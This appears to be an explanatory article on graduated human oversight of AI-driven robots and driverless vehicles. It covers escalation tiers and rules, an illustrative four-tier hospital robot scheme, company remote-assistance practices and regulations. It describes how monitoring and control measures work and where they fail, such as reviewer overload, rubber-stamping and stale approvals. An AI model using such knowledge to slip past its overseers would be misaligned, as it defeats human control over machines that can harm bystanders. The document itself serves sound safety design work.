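# Graduated human oversight of AI agents in the physical world: choosing the tiers and setting the escalation rules

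## What graduated oversight is and why physical machines need their own version

Graduated human oversight means supervising an automated machine more or less closely as its situation changes. A delivery robot may need nobody's attention in an empty basement corridor, but it needs a person within seconds when it is beside a patient who has fallen. The practice applies to hospital and warehouse robots, driverless cars, drones and laboratory instruments, which engineers now group together as physical AI. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines these as artificial systems that sense the physical world, model it and act on it in a continuous feedback loop.

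The two simpler alternatives to graduated oversight, constant supervision and no supervision, both fail as fleets grow. If a person must watch every machine all the time, the number of people limits the number of machines. If nobody watches, there is no reliable response to an unfamiliar failure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) starts from this dilemma in deciding where to place human attention. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the same problem in software, where detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent (a program that acts on its own toward a goal), but with hundreds somebody has to choose which agents deserve scrutiny.

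The running example is an invented fleet of 100 robots that carry medicines, meals and linen around a large hospital. All its numbers are illustrative.

### Tiers, escalation and the two errors

An *oversight tier* is a defined level of human supervision. It specifies what the person sees, what they may decide, what they must do, and how fast. In the hospital, a low tier might show the operator only a dot on a floor plan, while a high tier might require the operator to watch the camera picture and approve each movement. The definition needs a time limit because "an operator supervises the robot" could mean that help comes in two seconds or two minutes.

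*Escalation* is a move to a tier with more human supervision, and *relaxation* is the opposite move. The *escalation rule* is a function *r*(*x*) that takes the measurements *x* (how strange the scene looks, how near the closest person is, whether a sensor has failed) and returns the required tier. Tiers are numbered from 0 in order of increasing supervision, and the machine escalates whenever *r*(*x*) is higher than the current tier. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* similarly defines an escalation policy for software agents as a set of criteria for when an agent should pause for human input and when it should proceed. Such a policy has to balance the delay and distraction of an interruption against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

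An escalation rule can fail in two ways. A *missed escalation* is a case that needed a person and did not get one. A *needless escalation* is a call for a person in a case the machine would have handled safely. Suppose the 100 robots make 5,000 trips a day and ten of those trips need a person at some point. If a rule catches nine of the ten but also triggers a call on 2% of the other 4,990 trips, the operators receive about 109 calls a day, about 100 of them needless. A more sensitive threshold might catch the tenth case too, but it would also trigger more needless calls. With a given set of measurements, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so reducing both requires better measurements.

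*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that needless escalation reduces safety as well as wasting wages and patience. The paper models a guard that sends a coding agent's risky actions to a human reviewer. Each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes rubber-stamping more likely, so the guard's own policy degrades the judgement it relies on. In the model, safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. This result comes from modelling on scored data from coding agents, with no human subjects, so a hospital cannot use it to find its own peak. The mechanism seems likely to carry over to physical machines, though, so calling someone whenever in doubt is not automatically the cautious policy.

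People can oversee an agent's action before, during or after it. When approval is required beforehand, a robot waits at the lift until an operator confirms that it may enter. When an operator monitors the robot instead, it proceeds while the operator watches and can halt it, which helps only if the operator notices the problem and the command arrives in time. When review happens afterwards, someone examines the day's records and changes what the fleet does the next day. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents around language models, describes similar forms of oversight, but in its version of review, a software agent acts and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it or continues. Robots lack this separate commit step, so if a robot tips a tray of medicines onto the floor, review comes too late to prevent the spill.

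### From fixed levels to changing ones

The best-known scale of automation, a list of ten levels, came out of *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reprints a simplified version. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Levels 5, 6 and 7 roughly correspond to approval, intervention and later review. Apart from the veto window at level 6, the scale does not cover how long anyone has to respond or what happens if the decision is wrong.

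A scale also does not specify when to move along it. Older methods of dividing work between people and machines specified "who does what", and Inagaki argues for adding "and when". In his airliner example, pilots usually control both the sideways and the vertical path at takeoff, often give both to the automation while cruising, and may take one or both back for landing, so no fixed division of the two tasks would be practical. Inagaki traces this idea, called adaptive automation, to the 1970s. It emerged in 1974 during a University of Illinois project sponsored by the US Air Force, in which investigators found pilot and computer choosing reasonable but conflicting courses of action.

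Inagaki sorts the rules for switching work between human and machine by what triggers them: a defined critical event, a measurement of the operator's workload or performance, or a model that predicts the operator's state. Much of this research aimed to relieve an overloaded human by giving work to the machine. Escalation gives work to the human because the machine is in difficulty, and the human may be busy too. The older experiments are still relevant to who should trigger the switch, though their results are mixed. In some that Inagaki reviews, people performed better when they chose when to invoke automation. In others, computer-initiated switching worked better when workload changed abruptly, and tired subjects tended not to use the automation when they should have. These results count against relying on a busy operator to notice that a robot needs watching.

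Artificial intelligence researchers took up the same problem under the name adjustable autonomy. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe called whether and when to transfer control arguably the field's fundamental problem. They listed rules others had tried, which transferred control when the expected benefit exceeded that of deciding alone, when uncertainty was high, when an error could do significant harm, or when the agent lacked the ability to decide. They objected that such rules committed the agent to a single choice, which leaves an agent that hands over a decision waiting indefinitely if the person never reads the message.

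Their alternative was a planned sequence, such as the one they write as ADH, in which the agent first tries to decide by itself (A), then changes its arrangements with others to buy time (D), and finally hands the decision to a human (H). Scerri and colleagues ran such strategies for over six months in Electric Elves, a system at the University of Southern California in which software assistants rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch. An earlier version with rigid handovers had failed dramatically. The new one made many thousands of decisions about its own autonomy, and its builders judged them consistently sensible. Some users still wanted to insist on making the decision themselves in particular circumstances, so the builders added constraints that let them. Mistakes in Electric Elves led to late meetings or wrong lunch orders, and the assistants could buy time by telling colleagues about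 a delay. A robot has to buy time by slowing or stopping in a space that other people are using, and the consequences depend on where it is.

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a human could). At Level 2 the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures within its *operational design domain*, the places and conditions in which the manufacturer declares it fit to operate by itself. A car may have several driving features at different levels, but each feature's level is set by its design, so a Level 4 feature stays at Level 4 whether the car is on an empty road at night or outside a school at closing time. A buyer can therefore learn the human's general role from the SAE level,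 but a control room can't use it to determine whether someone should be watching a particular car at a given moment.

### What changes when the machine can touch things

Graduated oversight is already fairly well defined in software. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) sets out three tiers for AI agents that write code in regulated industries. For strategic decisions, the agent halts and generates nothing until a human has reviewed and approved the approach. In the middle tier, the agent writes and tests code alone, and a human approves its deployment. Where every measure of risk is low, the whole process runs automatically and people handle exceptions. The scheme works because halting does almost no harm, since the code stays the same while it waits for review.

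A robot's surroundings keep changing while the operator thinks. If a hospital robot moving at one metre per second carries on while its operator spends ten seconds opening the camera view and understanding the scene, it travels ten metres. If it stops instead, a trolley coming round the corner keeps moving towards it. Aviation has worked with tighter limits for decades. Inagaki notes that when an engine fails during the takeoff run, the pilots have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abort and begin braking. For combat aircraft about to hit the ground, he describes a system that warns the pilot and takes control if the pilot does not respond. In such cases, waiting for permission is dangerous. An escalation rule for a physical machine therefore needs a *fallback*, which is what the machine does by itself when it may not continue and no person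 has yet answered. Coding agents can largely do without one.

Stopping is not always the safe fallback, either. If an engine fails above a certain speed on the runway, the standard rule is to continue the takeoff. A delivery robot that stops in a hospital fire door makes the hospital more dangerous.

Many physical actions also cannot be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, questions whether kill switches and rollbacks will always work for AI agents, partly because some actions are irreversible. Software can cause irreversible harm too, since nobody can recall a leaked file. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a short call to a software service may affect a live bank or hospital. But the problem is much greater for physical machines. A programmer can rehearse most software changes on a copy and restore the old version. Zhu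 and Cai note that physical systems add difficulties such as sensing uncertainty, actuation error, wear and consequences that cannot always be reset. Human attention is therefore needed earlier. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* places it before an irreversible contact and in states that the robot's control policy never encountered in training, among other points.

Physical machines can also harm bystanders. Zhu and Cai describe an agentic system as a combination of model, surrounding software, environment and delegator, the person or institution that gives the system its authority. They distinguish affected people from delegators, because a person can suffer the consequences without having delegated anything, and they argue that affected people need separate channels for notice, complaint and remedy. A programmer who runs an agent on a private project has mostly accepted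 the risk personally, whereas a visitor walking past a hospital robot has not accepted any. Needless escalations take up the hospital's staff time, while patients and visitors bear much of the harm from missed ones. An operator that sets the escalation threshold to minimise its own burden will therefore have the robot call for help too rarely, even if every measurement is accurate.

### The general principle and what it leaves open

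The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the broadest recent statement of the idea. It followed a scientific meeting that May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of AI agents ends its list of ten principles with human oversight. Under this principle, people should make structured decisions at defined points, and how closely they are involved should depend on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They can oversee agents through approval, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. Agents should not get autonomy by default, but operators may relax the approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability.

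This principle is hard to dispute, and it applies to robots as well as software. But the cases that illustrate it are software agents that use websites, call tools or ask permission to run a command. A developer can often classify such actions by risk in advance, since deleting a database is risky whoever asks for it. A robot's actions are harder to classify in advance because their risk depends on the situation. Pushing open a door is harmless if the room behind it is empty but could injure a patient on crutches standing there. An oversight rule for robots must therefore rely on measurements of the situation, and the principle gives no guidance on which measurements to trust. It also doesn't specify how quickly the human must respond or what a moving machine should do while it waits.

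"Earned by performance" also needs explaining. Ten thousand trips through the hospital at night without a problem are weak evidence of how a machine will perform during visiting hours. The number of human interventions is also hard to interpret. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that one intervention can count at once as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence about autonomy unless people record these purposes separately. It adds that takeovers may fall while total human effort rises, because people have moved to labelling outcomes, auditing and maintaining the checks. A low number of takeovers may mean that the fleet is reliable or that its operators have stopped watching.

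A fleet operator who accepts the principle of graduated oversight still faces two questions. The first is how to specify the escalation rule: what to measure, where to set the thresholds, which tier each situation requires, and what the machine should do until somebody answers. The second is whether anyone can show that machines following the rule will behave safely, given that the fleet often has the fewest records of the situations that most need a person.

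## Choosing the tiers

An escalation rule selects a tier, so designers have to define the tiers before they can write the rule. The earlier definition is enough for one person and one machine, but a fleet needs a fuller one.

### The five parts of a tier

To be testable, each tier of oversight in a fleet must specify what the person sees, what they may decide, how long they have, how many machines they oversee, and what happens if they do not answer.

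Suppose the hospital's plan states only that "an operator approves entry to the lift". To check this, a tester has to put an operator at a screen and send requests. If the plan doesn't specify what the screen shows, an operator with a wide camera view may pass where one with a floor plan would fail. If it doesn't list the permitted decisions, the tester can't mark "wait for the next lift" as right or wrong. If it doesn't set a time limit, the tester can't pass or fail an answer that takes ninety seconds. And if it doesn't specify what the robot should do when the operator has left the desk, the tester can't judge the robot's behaviour in that case.

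Whether an operator can respond in time depends on the number of machines, which is easy to forget when planning a trial. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to handle each request and must answer within 60 seconds. If three robots call at the same moment, the operator answers them after 20, 40 and 60 seconds, all in time. If five call, the last two wait 80 and 100 seconds. Passing a trial with three robots therefore does not show that the same operator, with the same screen and task, would pass with five.

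### What remote staff may do at seven vehicle companies

Developers of driverless vehicles have given some of the most detailed public descriptions of oversight tiers in use. On 3 February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven of them questions about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the replies on 31 March together with its own findings, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Most of the information in the replies is supported only by the companies' own statements.

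The companies distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person advises the vehicle or permits a movement while the vehicle keeps control. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle directly. According to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, led an industry consortium's work on defining remote assistance. The consortium published the definition as a best practice in 2023. Six of the seven companies say their staff do not drive vehicles remotely, while the seventh, Tesla, allows it as a last step.

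At Waymo, which ran robotaxis in six US cities at the time, the car's driving software sends a question to a human agent when a scene is ambiguous. The agent replies with a fact or a suggested path, usually within seconds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that agents do not watch the cars continuously; about 70 are on duty for a fleet of 3,000. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves most of its questions before an agent answers, and it can reject the answer. In one example, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle, and agents need certification for each type they handle.

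A separate Event Response Team, based in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, the team's specially trained agents can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph (3 km/h), at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo wrote in February that nobody had done this outside training.

Tesla's operators have wider powers. They can change the car's path, nudge it a short way forwards or backwards, set a new waypoint and reboot its systems. If all of that fails, they may drive the car themselves. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Elsewhere, the letter requires the car to be stationary when direct input starts. A tester would need to know which of these two starting conditions the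 software enforces.

Remote driving lets a car stuck in a bad place move without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it, but safety then depends on the connection. Research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators* suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Late advice from a remote operator is less serious, provided the car checks it against the current scene.

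The table compares how far staff may go at each company and what the vehicle does when help fails to arrive.

| Company | Furthest that remote staff may go | Vehicle's behaviour without an answer or a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest a route, or approve a choice outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour | No description in the letter |
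| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop | Comes to a controlled stop; field staff may go to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Drive the vehicle at up to 10 mph | No description in the letter |
| Waymo | Prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Can pull over by itself |

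Some of the smaller differences are useful for designing tiers. Motional's vehicle stops, then sends its question with a proposed plan, which a human agent can approve or replace. Most of these exchanges happen at a standstill or very low speed, so a slow answer mainly causes delay. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet, and during a request they can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up and view its planned action. Motional's human agents receive data from the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin.

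May Mobility's system blocks commands that have expired. This matters for a moving machine because a person approves a command based on the scene at that moment, and a child may step into the scene a few seconds later.

None of the seven letters contains a complete tier. The gaps are mostly in the time limit and the number of machines per person. Waymo withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. Zoox describes a sensible rule of bringing in more staff or taking robotaxis out of service when its staff are too busy, but gives no figure for "too busy". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies also refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* that the figures would expose how limited the vehicles are. Waymo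 argues that the raw number of requests means little when the car resolves most of them alone. That is a fair point about the car's ability, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether each human agent has enough time to look properly.

### When advice works as permission

An incident in Austin, Texas, tested the claim that a vehicle can safely reject bad advice. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these as preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The account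 may change, since the full investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it sent because its sensors had not settled the matter. This seems a more likely explanation of the incident than the broader one from Markey's office, which treats it as grounds for doubting that any of these vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An agent who answers such a question is in effect giving permission, even if the company calls it advice, so the tier needs the safeguards that go with permission. For example, the car could accept "yes, it is a school bus" at once but require a second agent to confirm a "no", since a wrong "no" sends the car past children.

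The agent's answer is probably only part of Waymo's problem with school buses. Austin's school district had counted at least two dozen violations by late January. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that in November 2026 the federal vehicle safety regulator was investigating whether Waymo's 2025 software recall had worked.

### Tiers that depend on the place or the task

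The vehicle companies' arrangements mostly begin with a request from one vehicle, whereas *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) begins with the surroundings. It defines an *environment profile*, a set of rules for one kind of setting, and gives four examples. In simulation, force limits are loose and no action needs approval. On a real robot, the motion limits are tighter and the robot needs a way back to a safe earlier state. In spaces shared with people, some actions need approval, some zones are off limits, and the system interrupts the robot more readily. The testing profile adds logging. The robot's planning software stays the same in all four.

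A separate layer of software compares each action the robot requests with the active profile. It can allow the action, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a person. The layer might allow a request to fetch an object unchanged in simulation, but on a real robot it would lower the speed, narrow the permitted corridor and add a safety margin. If someone walks up while the robot is grasping the object, the layer pauses the robot and calls a person. Depending on the policy, that person may approve actions beforehand, approve only escalated ones, interrupt, take over, or review the record afterwards. If the layer fails, the robot halts.

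The option to modify an action carries over well to machines that move, because it reduces danger without using anyone's attention. A hospital robot that halves its speed beside a bed may not need an operator. Profiles also carry over, as a way to set the lowest tier allowed in each place. But a profile describes what a place is usually like, and it can be wrong at a given moment. In this design, the signal for a nearby person works only in the human-shared profile, which is largely why the system caught only about a quarter of human intrusions in simulated trials. A nurse walking through the basement at night is as easy to injure as one on the ward, so a robot should measure human presence everywhere and let the profile affect only its response.

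The design also assumes that a robot requests separate actions, such as "grasp" or "go to the lift". A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, may produce continuous motion without such requests. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting speed or working area instead. A "permission needed" tier must therefore apply to something the machine can hold back. For a robot that runs on such a model, crossing a marked line on the floor would be easier to control than "grasping".

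*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, the three-tier scheme for coding agents, assigns a tier to each task based on whether the code affects a function for which regulators require human oversight, how directly it affects customers, whether it can be reversed, and how sensitive the data are. A change to a bank's credit approval threshold goes to the strictest tier, while adding a field to an internal log proceeds automatically. If a task's tier is uncertain, it also goes to the strictest one. Each tier requires specific records, such as the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation. Work moves to a stricter tier immediately after an anomaly, but moving to a less strict one requires at least 20 clean deployments in a row and approval from compliance staff, among other conditions.

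Impact and reversibility matter just as much for robots, as do the required records and the slower route back to less supervision. The timing does not carry over, because the scheme classifies a task before work begins, but a robot's distance from the nearest patient can change several times a second. Sending every doubtful case to the strictest tier is also harder with robots, because that tier begins with a halt and so has to include somewhere safe for the robot to stop.

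### How many tiers to have

With only two tiers, running and stopped, the hospital would have to either let the robot carry on when it meets an unfamiliar trolley or stop it as if it had broken down. More tiers let the response fit the situation, but operators have to tell them apart. An operator who thinks a robot is waiting for permission, when it is only being monitored, will leave it alone while it keeps driving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* has four profiles and five forms of human authority, which make 20 possible combinations, probably more than an operator could tell apart during an alarm. Waymo reduces this problem by sending each request to a human agent certified for that type, so no agent has to learn every type.

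A good way to keep the number of tiers down is to merge any that require the same things of the operator. If two tiers differ only in how fast the robot drives, speed is a robot setting, and the operator needn't learn a separate tier for it.

Each boundary between tiers also needs its own evidence, because a rule may be good at detecting when a robot needs monitoring but poor at detecting when it needs to stop. To show with 95% confidence that the rule misses fewer than 1% of the cases at one boundary, a tester needs about 300 cases in a row without a miss, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is just under 0.05. This assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the robots will meet in use. Four tiers have three boundaries and need about 900 cases. Ten tiers, the number of levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, have nine boundaries and need about 2,700.

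At the illustrative hospital's rate of ten cases a day, collecting the evidence would take at least 90 days with four tiers and 270 with ten, even if the cases were spread evenly across the boundaries and the rule never missed one. In practice, the cases will be spread unevenly, usually with the fewest at the boundary before the strictest tier. Robots can also skip tiers, so four tiers allow six upward moves and ten allow 45. Testing every move separately would soon become impractical.

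### Four tiers for the hospital robots

Four tiers are a reasonable compromise for the fleet of 100 delivery robots. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Tier 0: logged only | Tier 1: monitored | Tier 2: permission needed | Tier 3: stopped, person on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | A dot on the floor plan; the full record afterwards | Live camera picture, planned path and reason for the call | The same, plus the one movement the robot proposes | The robot itself, and its last minute of video on a handheld screen |
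| What they may decide | Changes to routes and rules for later trips | Let the robot continue, slow it or halt it | Approve the movement, refuse it or choose another from a list | Move the robot by hand, unload it, restart it or withdraw it |
| How long they have | Until the end of the next working day | 10 seconds to open the picture | 60 seconds to answer; an approval expires after 5 seconds | 10 seconds for an operator to alert the ward; 3 minutes for someone to arrive |
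| Machines per person | 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| If nobody answers | The route moves to Tier 1 until someone has reviewed the records | The robot slows, goes to the nearest waiting bay and moves to Tier 2 | The call goes to a second operator, and after another 60 seconds the robot moves to Tier 3 | An alarm goes to the ward's senior nurse, who can release the brakes and push the robot aside |

A robot carrying linen might start in an empty basement corridor at Tier 0 and move to Tier 1 in a public corridor during visiting hours. If it reaches a lift with a patient's bed inside, it moves to Tier 2, waits clear of the doors and requests permission. If it bumps into someone, it goes straight to Tier 3.

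In Tier 2, the robot stops and proposes a plan, as Motional's vehicles do, and commands to it expire, as May Mobility's do. No tier includes remote driving. The hospital would gain less from remote driving than Tesla does on a public road, because someone in the building can reach any robot within minutes, and it would have to rely on a wireless link that may drop out between floors. Tier 0 has an entry for "nobody answers" because records provide no oversight if nobody reads them, and without a consequence the hospital might not notice for months that they were going unread.

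With all five parts filled in, the tester can write a trial for Tier 2. In the trial, three robots request the lift at the same moment, and in some runs the operator leaves the desk. The tier passes if every reply from the operator arrives within 60 seconds, no robot acts on an approval more than 5 seconds old, and every robot without an answer stays clear of the doors while its call goes to the second operator. The table also covers what happens when the staff are fully occupied. Two operators can monitor eight robots at Tier 1. A ninth robot would have no one monitoring it, so it should slow down and head for a waiting bay at once, without waiting ten seconds on a call that no one is free to take.

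## What laws and standards already require

Designers cannot choose every part of a tier freely, because six legal instruments already affect how people supervise machines that move by themselves. Some specify a tier or what triggers a call to a person, a few specify a response time, and the broadest sets only a goal.

### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, guard against trusting its output too readily, and override it. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use. The article allows graduated oversight but does not require it, and it sets no escalation trigger, time limit or number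 of machines per person. In practice, the hospital's stop command must work in every tier, including Tier 0.

The duty does not bind anyone yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists by name, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Road vehicles have a separate approval regime, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. A robot manufacturer should check how the amended Act treats machinery before relying on either date.

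*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, and that its oversight provisions are poorly suited to systems that act largely on their own. A delivery robot's risk changes between the basement and the ward. But the Act requires oversight measures to fit the context of use, so a manufacturer could comply by using a rule that changes the oversight tier. The Act's greater weakness is that a company with a vague rule could also claim to comply.

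The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is much more specific, and it applies to the hospital sooner, from 20 January 2027. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works in its own zone without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, the manufacturer must provide a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and give a few commands remotely. The information must show the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning completely and accurately, and must alert the person to dangers that need intervention. The person may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, but only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

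The illustrative tiers would probably need changes in a European hospital. Tier 0's dot on a floor plan is hardly a complete and accurate view, so the robot would also need live alerts and a picture that the operator can open at any time. In Tier 2, approving a movement resembles starting the machine, but choosing a different movement from the list seems to go beyond the commands the regulation permits, unless it leads to a safe position. The simplest fix would be to limit the list to "proceed", "wait" and "return to the bay". The regulation does not set response times or staffing ratios, and separate ISO standards set the distances a robot must keep from people.

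### Germany, the United Kingdom and the United Nations

Germany comes closest to fixing a tier by law. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, provided that a human "technical supervisor" can deactivate the vehicle and clear manoeuvres for it. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. It must then propose manoeuvres and provide the data needed to judge them. The supervisor assesses a proposal and may clear it. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and it must stop safely if the radio link fails.

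This is essentially the hospital's Tier 2, with a trigger and a fallback. It also avoids much of the confusion between advice and permission in the Austin school bus case, because a German supervisor clears a manoeuvre and so knows that the decision is about movement. The statute requires supervisors to deactivate the vehicle without undue delay when it signals the need, and to contact the passengers just as promptly once it has stopped, but it doesn't set a specific time limit for either.

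The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 received royal assent on 20 May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations, and the government has aimed to implement it fully in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car under graduated oversight may therefore stop counting as autonomous when it moves to a tier where somebody watches it, ready to intervene at once. A designer who wants such a tier in Britain needs to establish who is legally responsible for the driving while the car is in it.

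For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the Act provides for licensed operators responsible for detecting and responding to problems. In cars where a person may have to take over, the warning must give them enough time to do so. Both requirements are stated as goals, and any exact figures will have to come from the regulations or the individual authorisations.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers SAE Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins an emergency stopping manoeuvre, except in cases such as a severe failure. The 10-second figure suits someone already behind the wheel, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a remote operator who first has to open a camera feed. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems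 was due for a vote in June 2026. Its draft relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and leaves the design of remote supervision largely to the manufacturer.

### California's rules on remote staff

California has the most detailed rules on human overseers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted them on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes them as the most significant update since 2018. The rules apply on public roads, so they don't cover places such as hospital corridors.

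The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives legal force to the companies' distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. A person is driving remotely if they perform any part of the "dynamic driving task" in real time, as Tesla's operators clearly do when they steer a stuck car.

The line between giving information and driving is less clear when an assistant tells a car what its sensors are detecting. Under the same rules, the driving task includes recognising and classifying objects, as well as steering and braking. On a literal reading, an assistant who decides whether a vehicle is a school bus with active signals therefore appears to perform part of the driving task, although the DMV presumably meant such an answer to count as information.

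The classification matters because the duties differ. According to the California State Assembly, a company that uses remote drivers must tell the DMV which driving tasks they may perform, under what circumstances, and how it assigns people to them. Remote drivers and assistants both need a valid driving licence and must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. The DMV accepts foreign licences, so companies can run these operations from abroad. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of ordinary robotaxis have no such limit. The DMV's requirements for remote staff cover both test vehicles and vehicles in commercial service.

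California's autonomous vehicle regulations set two mandatory response times. Since 1 July 2026, a company has had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. The limit applies to both a dedicated telephone line and a two-way voice link at the vehicle. The state acted after incidents that included the December 2025 blackout, when a dispatcher's call to Waymo went unanswered for almost an hour. Emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reports that the company must pass this order to its vehicles within two minutes.

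Both limits cover calls from officials to the company. When a vehicle calls for help, the designer still chooses the deadline. The safety case must describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how long responses take, what data the assistant receives, the average and maximum connection delays, and how the company tested that its operations can cope with those delays. The California DMV therefore requires a company to explain its escalation rule, but the definition of the safety case sets no maximum delay beyond which the rule would automatically fail.

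The reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must now report every "immobilization", a stop in a live traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on site or remotely. The report includes how many minutes the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. A stop does not count if the car gets help from a remote assistant and then drives on by itself. The public will therefore learn about many of the cases where remote assistance failed, but not how often it was needed.

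California also regulates when a company may relax supervision of its whole fleet. Before testing without a driver, a company must complete 50,000 miles (80,000 km) with one for ordinary cars, or 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles. Driving 50,000 miles without a dangerous event would show with 95% confidence only that such events happen less than about once in 17,000 miles, assuming a constant rate, so the requirement sets a minimum amount of practice but doesn't prove safety. The DMV can also now reduce a fleet's size, area or operating hours, or require a person in the vehicle, whereas previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit. A designer in California should therefore make sure that the fleet can move to closer supervision on a regulator's order, even when the fleet's own measurements show no problem.

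### The federal gap that the Markey investigation exposed

No federal standard covers remote assistance in the United States. Senator Edward J. Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions, including a request for their average and worst-case delays. Aurora and Tesla provided neither. Nuro reported an average one-way delay of 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Motional gave 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 in the other direction. Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds.

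Waymo reported delays of 150 milliseconds for its domestic agents and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce. The overseas agents hold driving licences from their own countries, which the senator's office considers inadequate because the rules of the road differ between countries. But California accepts foreign licences. A sensible compromise would be to test every agent on the local traffic rules their answers depend on, such as when a car must stop for a school bus.

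The senator's office concludes that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because the figures are estimates of actual delays, not of the delay at which a company would stop a vehicle. A limit on connection delay alone would also leave out most of the wait. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, but about 67 metres in the five seconds an agent might take to understand the scene. It would be more useful to measure how old the agent's information about the scene is when the vehicle acts on the answer.

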